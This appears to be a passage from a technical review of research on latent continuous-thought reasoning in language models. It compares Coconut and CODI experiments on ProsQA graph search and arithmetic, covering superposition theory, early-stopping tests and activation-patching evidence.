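In *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, Xu and Sato (2026) come closest to proving that advantage. They treat a computation as a graph of operations, each using the results of earlier ones. A latent reasoning model can carry out all operations at the same depth together, so the number of steps it needs grows with the graph's depth, while a model that writes its steps does one operation at a time and needs a number that grows with the graph's size. These results again show how many steps suffice. But Xu and Sato also prove a limit, using the complexity classes $\mathsf{TC}^k$, which contain the problems that circuits of moderate size and depth $\log^k n$ can solve. With $\log^k n$ latent steps and wide enough vectors, a Coconut-style model can solve every problem in $\mathsf{TC}^k$, while a model that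 writes the same number of tokens can solve only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^{k-1}$.

For $k = 1$ this applies to reachability, which is in $\mathsf{TC}^1$ and, under standard but unproved assumptions, outside $\mathsf{TC}^0$. Under those assumptions, about $\log n$ thoughts are enough to solve the problem, but the same number of written tokens is not. The result doesn't rule out a written solution with $\log^2 n$ tokens, so it falls far short of showing that $n^2$ tokens are needed.

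Zhu and colleagues need $D$ thoughts, which can be almost as many as $n$, but $\log n$ could suffice if the model stores the reachable nodes for every starting point, not only for the root. If r reaches b within four steps and b reaches e within four, then r reaches e within eight, so the distance covered doubles with every pass. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) contains a proof along these lines for a transformer that feeds back the hidden states at all positions instead of a single vector. Each pass then requires much more computation, and the paper warns that the total can be large even with few passes.

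An ordinary transformer can use successive layers in the same way. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that $d$ layers are enough for any graph with up to $2^{(d-20)/2}$ nodes, so 30 layers are enough for 32 nodes. The result doesn't cover GPT-2's twelve layers, but the condition is sufficient rather than necessary, so twelve may still be enough for the graphs in ProsQA.

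A model that writes out its reasoning can draw each token at random. Xu and Sato show that this lets it approximate and sample from some probability distributions that a latent reasoning model without randomness cannot.

### The trained model

For their experiments, Zhu and colleagues trained a GPT-2-style model from scratch, with two layers, eight heads and vectors of 768 numbers. They used the ProsQA problems with three or four steps, 14,785 for training and 419 for testing, and gave every node its own token. In training stage $i$, the model runs $i$ latent steps and then has to predict the $i$-th node of the gold trace. One example in ten comes from an earlier stage.

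This model solved nearly all the test problems. Two-layer models that wrote out their steps or answered immediately solved about 75 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A model with twelve layers and twelve heads that wrote out its steps solved 83 percent.

The written baseline had a harder task than the comparison suggests, because it was trained to write only the gold trace, a single shortest path, and so had to pick the right branch at each node before exploring any of them. Amiri and colleagues trained transformers to write out an entire breadth-first search on random graphs with 5 to 35 nodes. Those models reached perfect accuracy, while models without written steps performed at chance level. The baseline's 75 percent accuracy therefore reflects the kind of trace it was trained on as well as the use of text instead of continuous vectors.

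Zhu and colleagues also don't report results for a two-layer model trained through Coconut's stages without feeding vectors back. Such controls did almost as well as Coconut in Hao and colleagues' experiments with the twelve-layer GPT-2. A two-layer model has much less capacity to follow paths while it processes the question, so the continuous thoughts probably matter more here, but the accuracy figures alone don't establish this.

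To see what the thoughts encode, Zhu and colleagues computed the inner product of each thought with each node's embedding. They grouped the nodes by whether the search could have reached them by that step, whether they were on the frontier, and whether they were on the gold path. The table gives averages over three training runs. From the second row down, each group includes the groups below it.

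| Nodes | Thought 1 | Thought 2 | Thought 3 | Thought 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not reachable | −0.32 | −0.15 | −0.03 | −0.25 |
| Reachable | 3.64 | 1.45 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Frontier | 5.20 | 2.59 | 2.02 | 2.23 |
| On the gold path | 6.59 | 4.85 | 5.96 | 9.35 |

As the lemma predicts, unreachable nodes have values close to zero and reachable nodes have higher ones. The three runs agree closely. But the lemma gives all reached nodes the same weight, whereas the trained model gives more weight to the frontier than to older nodes, and within the frontier, more to the gold path. In that respect, the model is closer to a breadth-first search that favors one branch than to the construction.

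The gold node's lead over the frontier average grows from 1.4 at thought 1 to 7.1 at thought 4. If the model uses the same matrix for input and output embeddings, as GPT-2 does, these inner products are logit-lens scores, and the leads correspond to probability ratios of about 4 and 1,200. By thought 4, the gold node is one of the two candidates named in the question, and the vector mostly points to the answer. The evidence that the vector encodes several alternatives at once is strongest at the first two thoughts.

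This readout is also close to what the training rewards, so high scores for several frontier nodes could reflect only uncertainty about the next node of the gold trace, as with Coconut's word probabilities.

Attention is more informative because training sets no direct target for it. In layer 1, link markers attend almost entirely to their own source and target, as in the construction. For layer 2, Zhu and colleagues measured the attention each link received, summed over the eight heads, as the model produced each thought.

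| Links | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source not reachable | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Source reachable | 2.12 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Source on the frontier | 2.12 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| On the gold path | 2.54 | 1.72 | 1.67 | 2.23 |

At step 1, the average link from a reachable source gets about 50 times as much attention as one from an unreachable source. At step 4 it gets only 2.4 times as much, and the spread within each group is larger than the difference between the two averages. The ratio falls partly through dilution, because the eight heads' total attention is fixed while the number of reachable links grows. But dilution doesn't explain why unreachable links gain attention, or why a link on the gold path gets nearly eight times as much as the average reachable one at the last step. The first two steps resemble the construction, but the last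 looks more like following one path with some attention left over for others.

Zhu and colleagues suspected that the gold traces caused the preference for the right path, so they trained a variant without them. At stage $i$, this model had to predict a node drawn at random from all those exactly $i$ links from the root. It also solved nearly every problem, which shows that a model can answer correctly without training on the gold path. Its inner products had a distribution similar to the original model's. A readable frontier is expected in this variant, because the best way to predict a random member of the frontier is to spread probability evenly over it. It is harder to explain in the original model, which was trained on only one correct path per problem and still gave weight to the other branches.

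### Why several branches keep comparable weight

The same six researchers offered an explanation in a second paper: Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Superposition*, follow one number through training. This number, $\mu$, is the strength with which a thought attends to a link because the link's source is in the thought. They call it the index-matching logit. To make the mathematics tractable, they assume that layer 1 already copies sources and targets correctly, replace softmax attention with a linear version, and leave out the second MLP. If the current thought contains node $u$ with weight $\lambda_u$, the next thought then contains node $v$ with weight

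$$\beta_v = \lambda_v + \mu \sum_{u \to v} \lambda_u$$

where $\lambda_v$ is zero for nodes not yet reached. The first term keeps the old nodes and the second follows the links. With $\mu = 0$, the search never moves.

A very large $\mu$ causes a different problem. With an extra link b→c in the seven-node graph, two links lead from the reached nodes to c and one leads to d. In thought 1, r, a and b each weigh 0.58, so the next thought contains $1.15\mu$ of c and $0.58\mu$ of d. If the model had to output a single next node, it would favor c over d by a factor of $e^{0.58\mu}$, which is 1.8 for $\mu = 1$ and about 320 for $\mu = 10$. At $\mu = 10$, the model would give d almost no weight because fewer links lead there, even though d is the only way to e.

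Training on the gold path prevents this. Zhu and colleagues show that $\mu$ changes at a rate proportional to

$$d_{\text{gold}} - F(\mu)$$

Here $d_{\text{gold}}$ is the number of links from reached nodes into the next node of the gold trace, and $F(\mu)$ is the average of the same count over all nodes, weighted by the probability the model currently gives each. In the example, $d_{\text{gold}}$ is 1, because the gold trace continues with d. At $\mu = 0$ the average is about 0.70, so $\mu$ grows. This moves more probability to c, which has two incoming links, and raises the average. When the average reaches 1, at $\mu \approx 1.15$, $\mu$ stops growing. At that point c has a probability of 0.23 and d has 0.12, so both branches remain.

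The limit exists because the node with the most incoming links is sometimes wrong, and the loss penalizes confidence in it. If the gold node had the most incoming links, $\mu$ would grow forever. It would also grow forever under a loss that rewards the total probability on all reachable nodes, since the model could then put everything on c at no cost. So the objective that names every reachable node drives the model toward a single branch, while the objective that shows only one path keeps several alive. (This loss differs from the random-frontier variant in the first paper, which penalizes the model whenever the node it favors isn't the one drawn.)

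On this account, superposition begins as ordinary uncertainty about the next node. The model never has to pick one, so the vector containing all the candidates goes back in, and layer 2 follows the links from each of them. The uncertainty turns into a search if the later steps also expand the less likely nodes. The attention table suggests that they do at first, but less and less afterwards.

Uneven weights could still make the answer wrong, because a wrong node might weigh more in the last thought than the right candidate. Suppose c weighs 0.6 and e only 0.2. The answer step adds the same bonus to both candidates, e and f, so e scores higher than c if the bonus is more than 0.4, the gap between their weights. It always scores higher than f, which has only the bonus. Zhu and colleagues prove that training, in their simplified model, balances the bonus against the weight of the thought so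 that the right candidate scores highest, as long as the gap in a new problem is no larger than the largest gap in the training data.

They tested the theory on another two-layer model, with the node labels shuffled, which reached 96.2 percent accuracy. As a proxy for $\mu$, they measured how much higher the attention logits were for frontier links than for other links. During the first stage, this difference rose and then leveled off at around 60 after about 125 epochs. Under a variant of the loss that rewards all reachable nodes, it kept rising to much higher values. Both results match the theory, although the theory doesn't predict the value at which the difference levels off.

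The second stage produced the best evidence that the model had learned a reusable step. The preference for frontier links appeared after far fewer epochs than in the first stage, and it carried over to the third and fourth thoughts, which the model had not yet practiced. Neither result would be expected if the model had memorized a separate rule for each thought. But neither paper removes a branch from a thought and checks whether that branch's descendants disappear from the next one, so the evidence that the trained model depends on its weaker branches is still indirect.

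## Pretrained models that solve ProsQA without their thoughts

The two-layer models that seem to search a graph in parallel were trained from random weights. Hao and colleagues made their original claim about GPT-2, a twelve-layer model pretrained on ordinary text. Before interpreting the thought vectors of such a model, it makes sense to check whether removing them changes its answers. Two groups did this and found that the answers on ProsQA almost never changed.

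### Ending the thoughts early

Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B with both Coconut and CODI on ProsQA, GSM8k-Aug and PrOntoQA, an older logic test with invented categories like those in ProsQA. In one PrOntoQA problem, Max is a vumpus, and the model must judge whether "Max is not wooden" is true, which takes six steps. They ended the latent reasoning after zero to five of the usual six thoughts and compared the answers.

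They recorded two numbers for each problem. The *first match* is the smallest number of thoughts that produces the six-thought answer. The *stable match* is the smallest number from which the answer no longer changes. Suppose a model answers Tom's problem like this:

| Thoughts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | scrompus | scrompus | lempus | scrompus | lempus | lempus | lempus |

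The first match is 2 and the stable match is 4. With only two possible answers, a model that guessed would often match by luck, so the stable match is the safer measure. The next table gives the average stable match as a percentage of the full reasoning. For the models that write out their reasoning, Dilgren and Wiegreffe removed whole written steps instead of thoughts.

| Base model | Dataset | Written steps | Coconut | CODI |
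|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | ProsQA | 97.7 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| GPT-2 | PrOntoQA | 47.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| GPT-2 | GSM8k-Aug | 99.3 | 69.0 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | ProsQA | 74.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | PrOntoQA | 54.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8k-Aug | 90.6 | 22.5 | 37.7 |

For GPT-2 with Coconut on ProsQA, the average and standard deviation are both 0.0, so the answer the model gave straight after the question was its final answer on all 500 test problems. For Llama with Coconut, the reported standard deviation corresponds to a single problem on which one thought changed the answer.

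These percentages measure agreement with the model's own later answer, not with the correct answer. GPT-2 with CODI answered only 81.6 percent of ProsQA questions correctly, but its answer before the first thought also nearly always matched its final one, so its thoughts rarely corrected a mistake.

PrOntoQA is a poor test of search. Dilgren and Wiegreffe noticed that a simple rule solves every problem in it: from each node, move to the child that has the most children of its own. For example, Max is a vumpus and a lorpus. Vumpus has two children and lorpus has one, so the rule gives vumpus. A name with more children also appears more often in the question, so a model could pass the test by counting how often each name appears.

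On arithmetic, by contrast, GPT-2 with Coconut needed about four of its six thoughts before its answer settled, and Llama with Coconut needed between one and two. Llama's low number doesn't necessarily mean it used its thoughts efficiently, since it scored only 35.7 percent on GSM8k-Aug, compared with 30.1 percent for a Llama that answered immediately. Because the thoughts affect answers on arithmetic, Dilgren and Wiegreffe used only GSM8k-Aug when they later tried to decode whole solutions.

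Their result conflicts with the idea that Coconut solves ProsQA by searching in its thoughts. They acknowledge that a model may still search while it reads the question. It might also search in its thoughts even though it already has the answer, but that search couldn't account for its accuracy.

### One model that can answer in three ways

If the thoughts aren't needed, something else must explain why Coconut does so much better than a model that answers immediately. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's replication with GPT-2, Coconut scored 98.0 percent on ProsQA and the direct-answer model scored 76.0 percent. Training could explain the gap, because the direct-answer model never saw a worked solution and made 25 passes over the data, while Coconut made 50.

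To remove these differences, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained single models that can answer directly, in written steps or through thoughts, a design they took from Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues. Markers after the question tell the model which mode to use. For the Coconut version, the training loss is

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{latent}} + \beta L_{\text{written}} + \gamma L_{\text{direct}}$$

and the CODI version adds the term that matches the hidden states of student and teacher. All three modes therefore share the same weights and the same training problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in each mode.

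| Model | ProsQA, direct | ProsQA, written | ProsQA, thoughts | GSM8k-Aug, direct | GSM8k-Aug, written | GSM8k-Aug, thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Coconut | 94.2 | 88.2 | 94.2 | 22.4 | 41.3 | 22.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Coconut | 99.8 | 98.4 | 99.8 | 29.2 | 59.4 | 30.1 |
| GPT-2, CODI | 79.8 | 72.6 | 80.0 | 27.8 | 37.2 | 33.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, CODI | 96.8 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 36.1 | 53.6 | 33.7 |

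On ProsQA, direct answering does exactly as well as using Coconut's thoughts and comes within 0.4 points of using CODI's. On PrOntoQA, the largest difference is 0.3 points. So nearly all of the advantage over an ordinary direct-answer model comes from training.

GPT-2's accuracy when answering directly also depends on the training method. It answered 94.2 percent of ProsQA correctly after training with Coconut, which gradually removes the written steps. After training with CODI, which also uses written solutions but doesn't shorten them in stages, it reached only 79.8 percent, not much better than the 76.0 percent of the model trained without written solutions. This fits Hao and colleagues' accuracy table, in which every GPT-2 trained with gradual removal did well, with or without continuous thoughts. Llama reached at least 96.8 percent with either method, so the staged schedule seems to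 help the smaller model most.

In the early-stopping experiment, ordinary Coconut and CODI models also solved ProsQA without their thoughts. This matters because the models in this section were trained with a direct-answer term in the loss, which explicitly rewards them for doing without thoughts. An ordinary Coconut model has no such term, so it might have depended on its thoughts more.

The arithmetic results are harder to interpret. Compared with direct answering, using thoughts raised accuracy by 5.9 points for GPT-2 with CODI, lowered it by 2.4 points for Llama with CODI, and made almost no difference with Coconut. Cywiński and colleagues had found a gain of 4.9 points for Llama with CODI. The combined training also made latent reasoning much worse. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's experiments, Llama with CODI scored 56.0 percent after the usual training and 33.7 percent after three-mode training,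 and GPT-2 with Coconut fell from 33.1 to 22.1 percent. Learning three modes at once probably lowers a small model's arithmetic accuracy considerably, so the comparison may understate what thoughts contribute in a model trained only to use them. On ProsQA, the combined training lowered latent reasoning accuracy by at most four points.

### The answer is there from the start

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also removed the thoughts from a GPT-2 trained with Coconut on ProsQA. Given only the question, the model wrote the correct answer on 96.6 percent of the problems, compared with 99.0 percent when it had six thoughts. In a further comparison that included SmolLM2, a family of small open-weight models, they scored only the two candidate answers, and removing the thoughts lowered accuracy by at most 1.0 point.

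This fits their logit-lens readings, in which the final answer had the highest probability at every thought. They call the model's behavior a *shortcut*. Coconut's training allows it because no written steps remain in the last stages, so the loss depends only on the answer. If a model can already work out the answer from the question, the loss does not require it to keep intermediate nodes in its vectors.

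A model that solves 96.6 percent of new problems may well be tracing the links inside its twelve layers. That would be a legitimate way to solve them, although the word "shortcut" could suggest a trick like the counting rule for PrOntoQA. Neither group worked out how the models get the answer from the question.

The thoughts do seem to help on a few problems. GPT-2 solved 17 of the 500 test problems with its thoughts but not without them. In these cases, the target had only about 25 to 35 percent of the probability, and entities that were neither the target nor near the current node had about 70 percent. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that repeated passes can strengthen an initially weak answer, which they compare to an echo chamber. If so, the thoughts would be helping without searching through several branches.

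On PrOntoQA, support for the correct answer weakened during the thoughts. Before the first thought, the correct label, "True" or "False", had about 93 percent of the two labels' combined probability. Its share fell to about 60 percent during the thoughts and recovered only after the last one.

### Models trained from scratch

An earlier version of the paper, *The Illusion of Superposition in Latent CoT via Soft Thinking*, covered only pretrained models and found evidence against superposition in all of them. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues then added models trained from random weights, which gave a different result.

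Rizvi-Martel and colleagues used the model design and training stages of *Reasoning by Superposition*, with a vocabulary of only 40 tokens. In the two-layer model, the thoughts changed from step to step. On four-step problems, the correct next node had the largest share of probability at the intermediate steps, and its wrong neighbors kept a substantial share. They also trained a second model to write out the gold traces before switching it to Coconut. It showed a similar pattern, with slightly more probability on the correct node.

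Without their thoughts, these models' accuracy also fell, from 94.5 to 13.8 percent with two layers and from 96.2 to 16.0 percent with four. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite the paper as confirming that models trained from scratch run a parallel breadth-first search on ProsQA, but the results don't show that the model expands the candidates together. They show only that several candidates are readable in the thoughts and that the model fails when all the thoughts are missing.

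### How accuracy can fall below 50 percent

A score of 13.8 percent needs an explanation because guessing between two candidates would give 50 percent. If the test had compared only the two candidates, the model would have chosen the wrong one on 86 percent of the problems. Reversing its choices would then have recovered most of the right answers, which would have shown that the model could distinguish the right answer from the wrong one without its thoughts.

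This is because the model's answer in *Reasoning by Superposition* is the highest-scoring token in the entire vocabulary, not just the higher-scoring of the two candidates. It can therefore also fail by naming a third node.

Training makes this kind of mistake likely. The model learns to name a node one link from the root after one thought, a node two links away after two, and so on. It sees the answer marker only after enough thoughts to cover the whole path, which is three or four in these problems. If the marker comes right after the question, which never happens in training, the model may wrongly name a node near the root, even if it could have told which candidate was reachable.

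The drop of 80 points therefore combines the loss of whatever the model had computed in its thoughts with the loss of the cue to give a final answer. A fairer baseline is the two-layer models that *Reasoning by Superposition* trained to answer immediately, which solved about 75 percent of the problems. Against that baseline, the thoughts add about 20 points. This is still a large benefit, and it supports the conclusion that a two-layer model gains from its thoughts. Scoring only the two candidates after removing the thoughts, as in the comparison with SmolLM2, would have given a cleaner estimate.

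The drop to 13.8 percent was also unusually large. Across three random seeds, the two-layer model averaged 96.0 percent with thoughts and 30.9 percent (standard deviation 8.4 points) without them.

The result for the pretrained GPT-2 doesn't have this problem. Its training also always put written steps or thoughts between the question and the answer, but it still answered correctly when the thoughts were removed. That is strong evidence that it didn't need them, whereas a wrong answer could have had several causes.

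### Width and depth

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues argue that superposition appears only in models with limited capacity, because larger ones learn shortcuts. They varied vector length and the number of layers separately. A two-layer model with vectors of 768 numbers has about 15 million parameters, and models with shorter vectors have far fewer. The table shows percent accuracy by vector length.

| Vector length | 2 layers, with thoughts | 2 layers, without | 4 layers, with thoughts | 4 layers, without |
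|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64.9 | 62.3 | 63.2 | 62.5 |
| 128 | 67.1 | 60.6 | 61.3 | 60.4 |
| 256 | 75.4 | 27.2 | 66.6 | 60.6 |
| 384 | 91.6 | 57.8 | 90.5 | 32.7 |
| 768 | 96.7 | 32.0 | 96.2 | 16.0 |

Models with short vectors barely learned the task, and their thoughts made little difference. Accuracy with thoughts passed 90 percent only when the vectors had 384 numbers. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues give a theoretical minimum length that grows in proportion to the number of nodes in the graph, typically about 28. The two-layer construction needs longer vectors, with three numbers for each of the 40 tokens, or 120, plus some for positions. Training produced a good solution only when the vectors were about three times that long.

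The columns without thoughts also support the explanation for scores below 50 percent. Without thoughts, the two-layer model scored 62.3 percent with vectors of 64 numbers but only 32.0 percent with vectors of 768. The wider model had learned a procedure in which the number of thoughts determines what to output, and removing the thoughts disrupted that procedure. Its lower score surely doesn't mean that it had less information about the graph.

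Adding width increased the number of parameters but made the models rely more on their thoughts. So total capacity can't be why large models ignore their thoughts, and depth is a better candidate. The next table shows averages and standard deviations over three runs, all with vectors of 768 numbers.

| Layers | With thoughts (%) | Without thoughts (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.0 ± 0.9 | 30.9 ± 8.4 | 65.1 ± 9.0 |
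| 4 | 96.9 ± 1.2 | 33.2 ± 25.0 | 63.7 ± 23.7 |
| 8 | 83.4 ± 2.5 | 67.9 ± 5.5 | 15.4 ± 3.1 |
| 12 | 71.7 ± 8.8 | 54.4 ± 23.4 | 17.3 ± 26.8 |

The deeper models depended less on their thoughts. Their vectors also differed from those of the shallower models. On four-step problems, unrelated entities had the largest share of the probability throughout, and the target appeared from the second step on. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues take this as a sign of shortcuts.

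If so, the shortcuts weren't very good. The deeper models did worse overall, and without thoughts the twelve-layer ones averaged only a little above the 50 percent expected from guessing. The pretrained GPT-2, which also has twelve layers, scored 96.6 percent without thoughts. The deep models trained from scratch may have learned neither the search nor a reliable way to do without it. The three twelve-layer runs also varied too much to establish whether the thoughts mattered at that depth.

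### Does pretraining teach a model to commit to one word?

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that pretraining is also part of the explanation. A language model learns to predict the next word, and usually only one word follows in the training text, so they propose that its last layers learn to commit to a single token. Coconut feeds back the output of the last layer, so the next input can't include alternatives that have disappeared by then.

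To test this, they averaged the embeddings of several random tokens, with equal weights, and fed the result to Qwen2-1.5B, a pretrained model with 28 layers. They then applied the logit lens at different depths and measured the entropy of the probabilities,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

which is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. In the pretrained model, entropy fell sharply in the final layers, however many tokens were in the mixture. In a copy with random weights, it stayed high throughout. They found a similar collapse when QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, received probability-weighted mixtures of word embeddings as inputs, although most of those mixtures were already close to a single word.

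The copy with random weights is a weak control. An untrained network hasn't learned which words are likely to come next, so its entropy should be high even if its input is one ordinary token. Low entropy in the trained model shows only that it made a confident prediction. The predicted token needn't be in the mixture, and information about the mixed tokens could survive in directions that the logit lens doesn't detect. The model could also retrieve that information from earlier layers through attention when it computes later thoughts.

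Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also found that the fine-tuned GPT-2 had low entropy at its thoughts in all twelve layers. The two-layer model trained from scratch had higher entropy at its thoughts than at written steps. This difference fits the idea that pretraining encourages a model to commit to one alternative. But a GPT-2 that already has the answer should have low entropy at every thought, whether or not its layers could hold several alternatives.

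The model that learned to write gold traces before its Coconut training had also been trained to predict single tokens, but its thoughts still spread probability over several nodes. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conclude that next-token training can't be the only cause of the collapse. Training on a large amount of ordinary text may have a stronger effect than training on a few thousand short paths, but this experiment can't separate the effects of the amount of training and the kind of text.

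Comparing the fine-tuned GPT-2 with the small models doesn't isolate pretraining either, because they also differ in depth, how they split names into tokens, and training objective. The small models are trained to name an intermediate node after each number of thoughts, while GPT-2 is trained only on the answer in its last training stages. A readable set of neighbors is therefore closer to the small models' objective, and a readable answer is closer to GPT-2's. A cleaner test would train a pretrained and a randomly initialized model of the same depth with the same tokens and objective.

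These results don't contradict the proof in *Reasoning by Superposition*, because a model with only two layers needs its thoughts to follow the whole path. GPT-2 may be able to do without them because its twelve layers follow several links while it reads the question. If so, it should start to need them on graphs with much longer paths, but neither group tested GPT-2 on such graphs.

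## Intermediate numbers in CODI's six thoughts

Pretrained models can solve ProsQA without their continuous thoughts, but their answers to arithmetic problems often change when the thoughts are missing. Arithmetic is therefore a better place to look for reasoning steps that a model uses.

### The first decoded numbers

In the first version of the Coconut paper, Hao and colleagues used the logit lens to decode the first thought from one arithmetic problem, whose answer is 3 × 3 × 60 = 540. The top words included 180 and 9. Either could be the first intermediate result, since the model can start with 3 × 60 or 3 × 3. Hao and colleagues took this as a sign that the thought encodes several ways of solving the problem. As with the probabilities on ProsQA, the mix of numbers could also reflect uncertainty about a single choice, and one example doesn't show how common the pattern is.

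Shen and colleagues checked CODI more broadly. For problems the model answered correctly, they compared the top five words decoded from each of its six thoughts with the intermediate results in the gold trace. The match rate was 97.1 percent for problems with one intermediate result, 83.9 percent for two and 75.0 percent for three. The paper doesn't give a chance rate, although each problem allows 30 opportunities to match and small whole numbers are common in school problems. Because the check excluded problems that CODI got wrong, it also can't show whether a wrong number in a thought goes with a wrong answer.

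They also listed the inputs that received the most attention at each position. In Walt's problem, the list for the position that yields 24 includes 4, 6 and 41, and the list for the position that yields 28 includes those three numbers and the earlier 24. Each list includes the numbers the model would need to combine, but it also includes every number in the question, so it is only weak evidence that the model fetches the numbers it needs. One of the researchers later told somebody who reproduced them that the lists average attention over all heads and layers, which would make it hard to see a single head that fetches exactly the right number.

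Shen and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write only the numbers they had decoded from CODI, for example "20, 7, 27", followed by the answer 9. It scored 34.0 percent on GSM8k, well below CODI's 43.7. The extra passes between CODI's readable numbers probably explain little of the gap, because a second version that wrote an operator before each number, and so had extra passes too, reached only 35.7 percent. CODI therefore seems to gain something from its thoughts that a list of decoded results leaves out.

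In the other experiment, the student learned from a separate, frozen teacher and was not trained to write solutions. Accuracy fell to 27.1 percent, and the thoughts no longer decoded to anything meaningful. When the student was also trained to write solutions, accuracy rose to 42.2 percent. This supports Dilgren and Wiegreffe's warning that readable thoughts may result from training on written steps.

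### The third and fifth thoughts

Cywiński and colleagues, whose three-mode design Dilgren and Wiegreffe borrowed, tested whether CODI uses the numbers that the logit lens shows. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8k and on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions. Using thoughts improved the model's score modestly on GSM8k but much more on MultiArith, a set of simpler multi-step problems, where it scored 67.8 percent when answering directly and 83.3 percent with thoughts.

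For the interpretability tests, they wrote 20 templates for three-step word problems and filled them with numbers from 1 to 10, usually to make 1,000 prompts. In one prompt, a team starts with 3 members and recruits 5 more. Then each current member recruits 2 additional people, and the question is how many people are on the team. The first recruitment brings the team to 3 + 5 = 8 members, who then recruit 8 × 2 = 16 people, for a total of 8 + 16 = 24.

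The logit lens gave 8 at the third thought and 16 at the fifth. Most of the other readouts had low probabilities and no clear meaning. The table shows these results alongside those for Walt's problem, which Shen and colleagues ran on their own CODI model.

| Vector, counted from the opening marker | Top word in Walt's problem | Value in the team problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | none clear |
| 2 | ! | none clear |
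| 3 | 28 | 8 |
| 4 | !" | none clear |
| 5 | 28 | 16 |
| 6 | >> | none clear |
| 7 | 28 | none clear |

The model produces one vector at the opening marker and one at each of six latent steps, for a total of seven. Shen and colleagues' code feeds only the first six back into the model and discards the seventh. Both problems have clear numbers only at odd positions, but the first intermediate result appears at position 1 in one problem and position 3 in the other.

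Neither readout contains the final answer, which is 13 for Walt and 24 for the team. Cywiński and colleagues attribute this to training, since the teacher's solutions leave out the last step. Across their prompts, the two intermediate values had high probabilities at the third and fifth thoughts even when the model answered incorrectly. So on some problems the model had the right intermediate values and went wrong afterwards. Shen and colleagues could not have seen this because they checked only correct answers.

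Cywiński and colleagues also varied the number of latent steps. Accuracy rose sharply with the fifth step and did not improve with the sixth. This timing is consistent with how CODI passes information on. *Latent reasoning sprint 4*, a later post about the same model, explains that the closing marker never receives a thought directly. It reads only the keys and values, the stored vectors that attention uses, from earlier positions. The number 16 appears at the top of the network as the fifth thought, and it enters the lower layers' keys and values only when the fifth latent step takes that thought as input.

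### Swapping thoughts between problems

To test whether the model depends on these vectors, Cywiński and colleagues replaced one thought at a time with an average of thoughts from other prompts, which had either the same intermediate values or different ones. Averaging removes most of what is specific to a single prompt and keeps what the prompts share.

At the third and fifth positions, replacing the vector with one that had the same values left accuracy unchanged, while using one with different values clearly lowered it. At the other positions, neither replacement had an effect. Random vectors in the last two positions, the sixth and seventh, didn't lower accuracy either. Only the result for the sixth is informative, because no later step in CODI's design uses the seventh vector.

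A drop in accuracy could still mean that the foreign vector had merely disrupted the model, so Cywiński and colleagues looked at which wrong answers the model gave. Suppose another team starts with 4 members, recruits 6, and then each member recruits 2 people. The second intermediate value is 10 × 2 = 20 and the answer is 30. If the fifth thought in the original problem holds 20 instead of 16, the model should add 20 to the original 8.

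| Fifth thought comes from | Second value | Expected answer to the original problem |
|---|---|---|
| The original problem (3, 5, 2) | 16 | 8 + 16 = 24 |
| A problem with the same values (2, 6, 2) | 16 | 8 + 16 = 24 |
| A problem with different values (4, 6, 2) | 20 | 8 + 20 = 28 |

The answer 28 is wrong for both problems, like the answer 7 in the patched version of Walt's problem. Without patching, the model almost never gave the answer expected after a swap. Patching the fifth thought with an average for a different value produced that answer much more often than leaving it unpatched or patching it with a random vector. This worked whether the averages came from the same template or other templates.

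The logit lens alone could not have shown that later computation uses a quantity from this position as the second intermediate value. Averages from other templates also work, so the model must encode that quantity in at least partly the same way in problems about teams and problems about other subjects.

However, the model did not give the expected answer very often. Cywiński and colleagues point out that they changed one vector while the question still contained the original numbers. They had also found signs of both intermediate results and the final answer in the model's activations on the question itself, before any thoughts. The model therefore seems to have two sources for the same number, and it doesn't always use the one in the thought.

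In another experiment, Cywiński and colleagues removed the competing source by averaging the activations on each template's question over 50 versions with different numbers. This blurred the numbers but kept the type of problem, and the model then almost never answered correctly. Restoring the original thoughts raised accuracy to about 20 percent, compared with 55 percent on intact prompts. Thoughts averaged over other prompts with the same intermediate values worked equally well, but thoughts with different values didn't help.

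So the two intermediate values account for nearly all the useful information the thoughts supplied in this test. The gap between 20 and 55 percent is harder to explain. Some templates may need a number from the question for their last step, and the averaging would have blurred it. Walt's problem, for example, needs 41, while the team problem needs only 8 and 16.

### Which thoughts store and which compute?

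Readable numbers alternate with apparent noise in CODI's thoughts. Shen and colleagues suggested that the unreadable vectors were placeholders or transitional states, because a transformer might need more than one pass for each intermediate result. *Scratchpad Thinking* (Goyal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more specific cycle for a CODI model based on GPT-2, in which even-numbered steps serve as a scratchpad for numbers and odd-numbered steps carry out the operations on them.

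Goyal and colleagues used attention analysis, activation patching and sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to represent a hidden vector with a small number of active features. Interfering with numerical features hurt performance most at the storage steps. When they forced the model to answer early, accuracy jumped after the computation steps. Cywiński and colleagues worked on a different base model and learned of this study only late in their own. They consider the two sets of results largely consistent.

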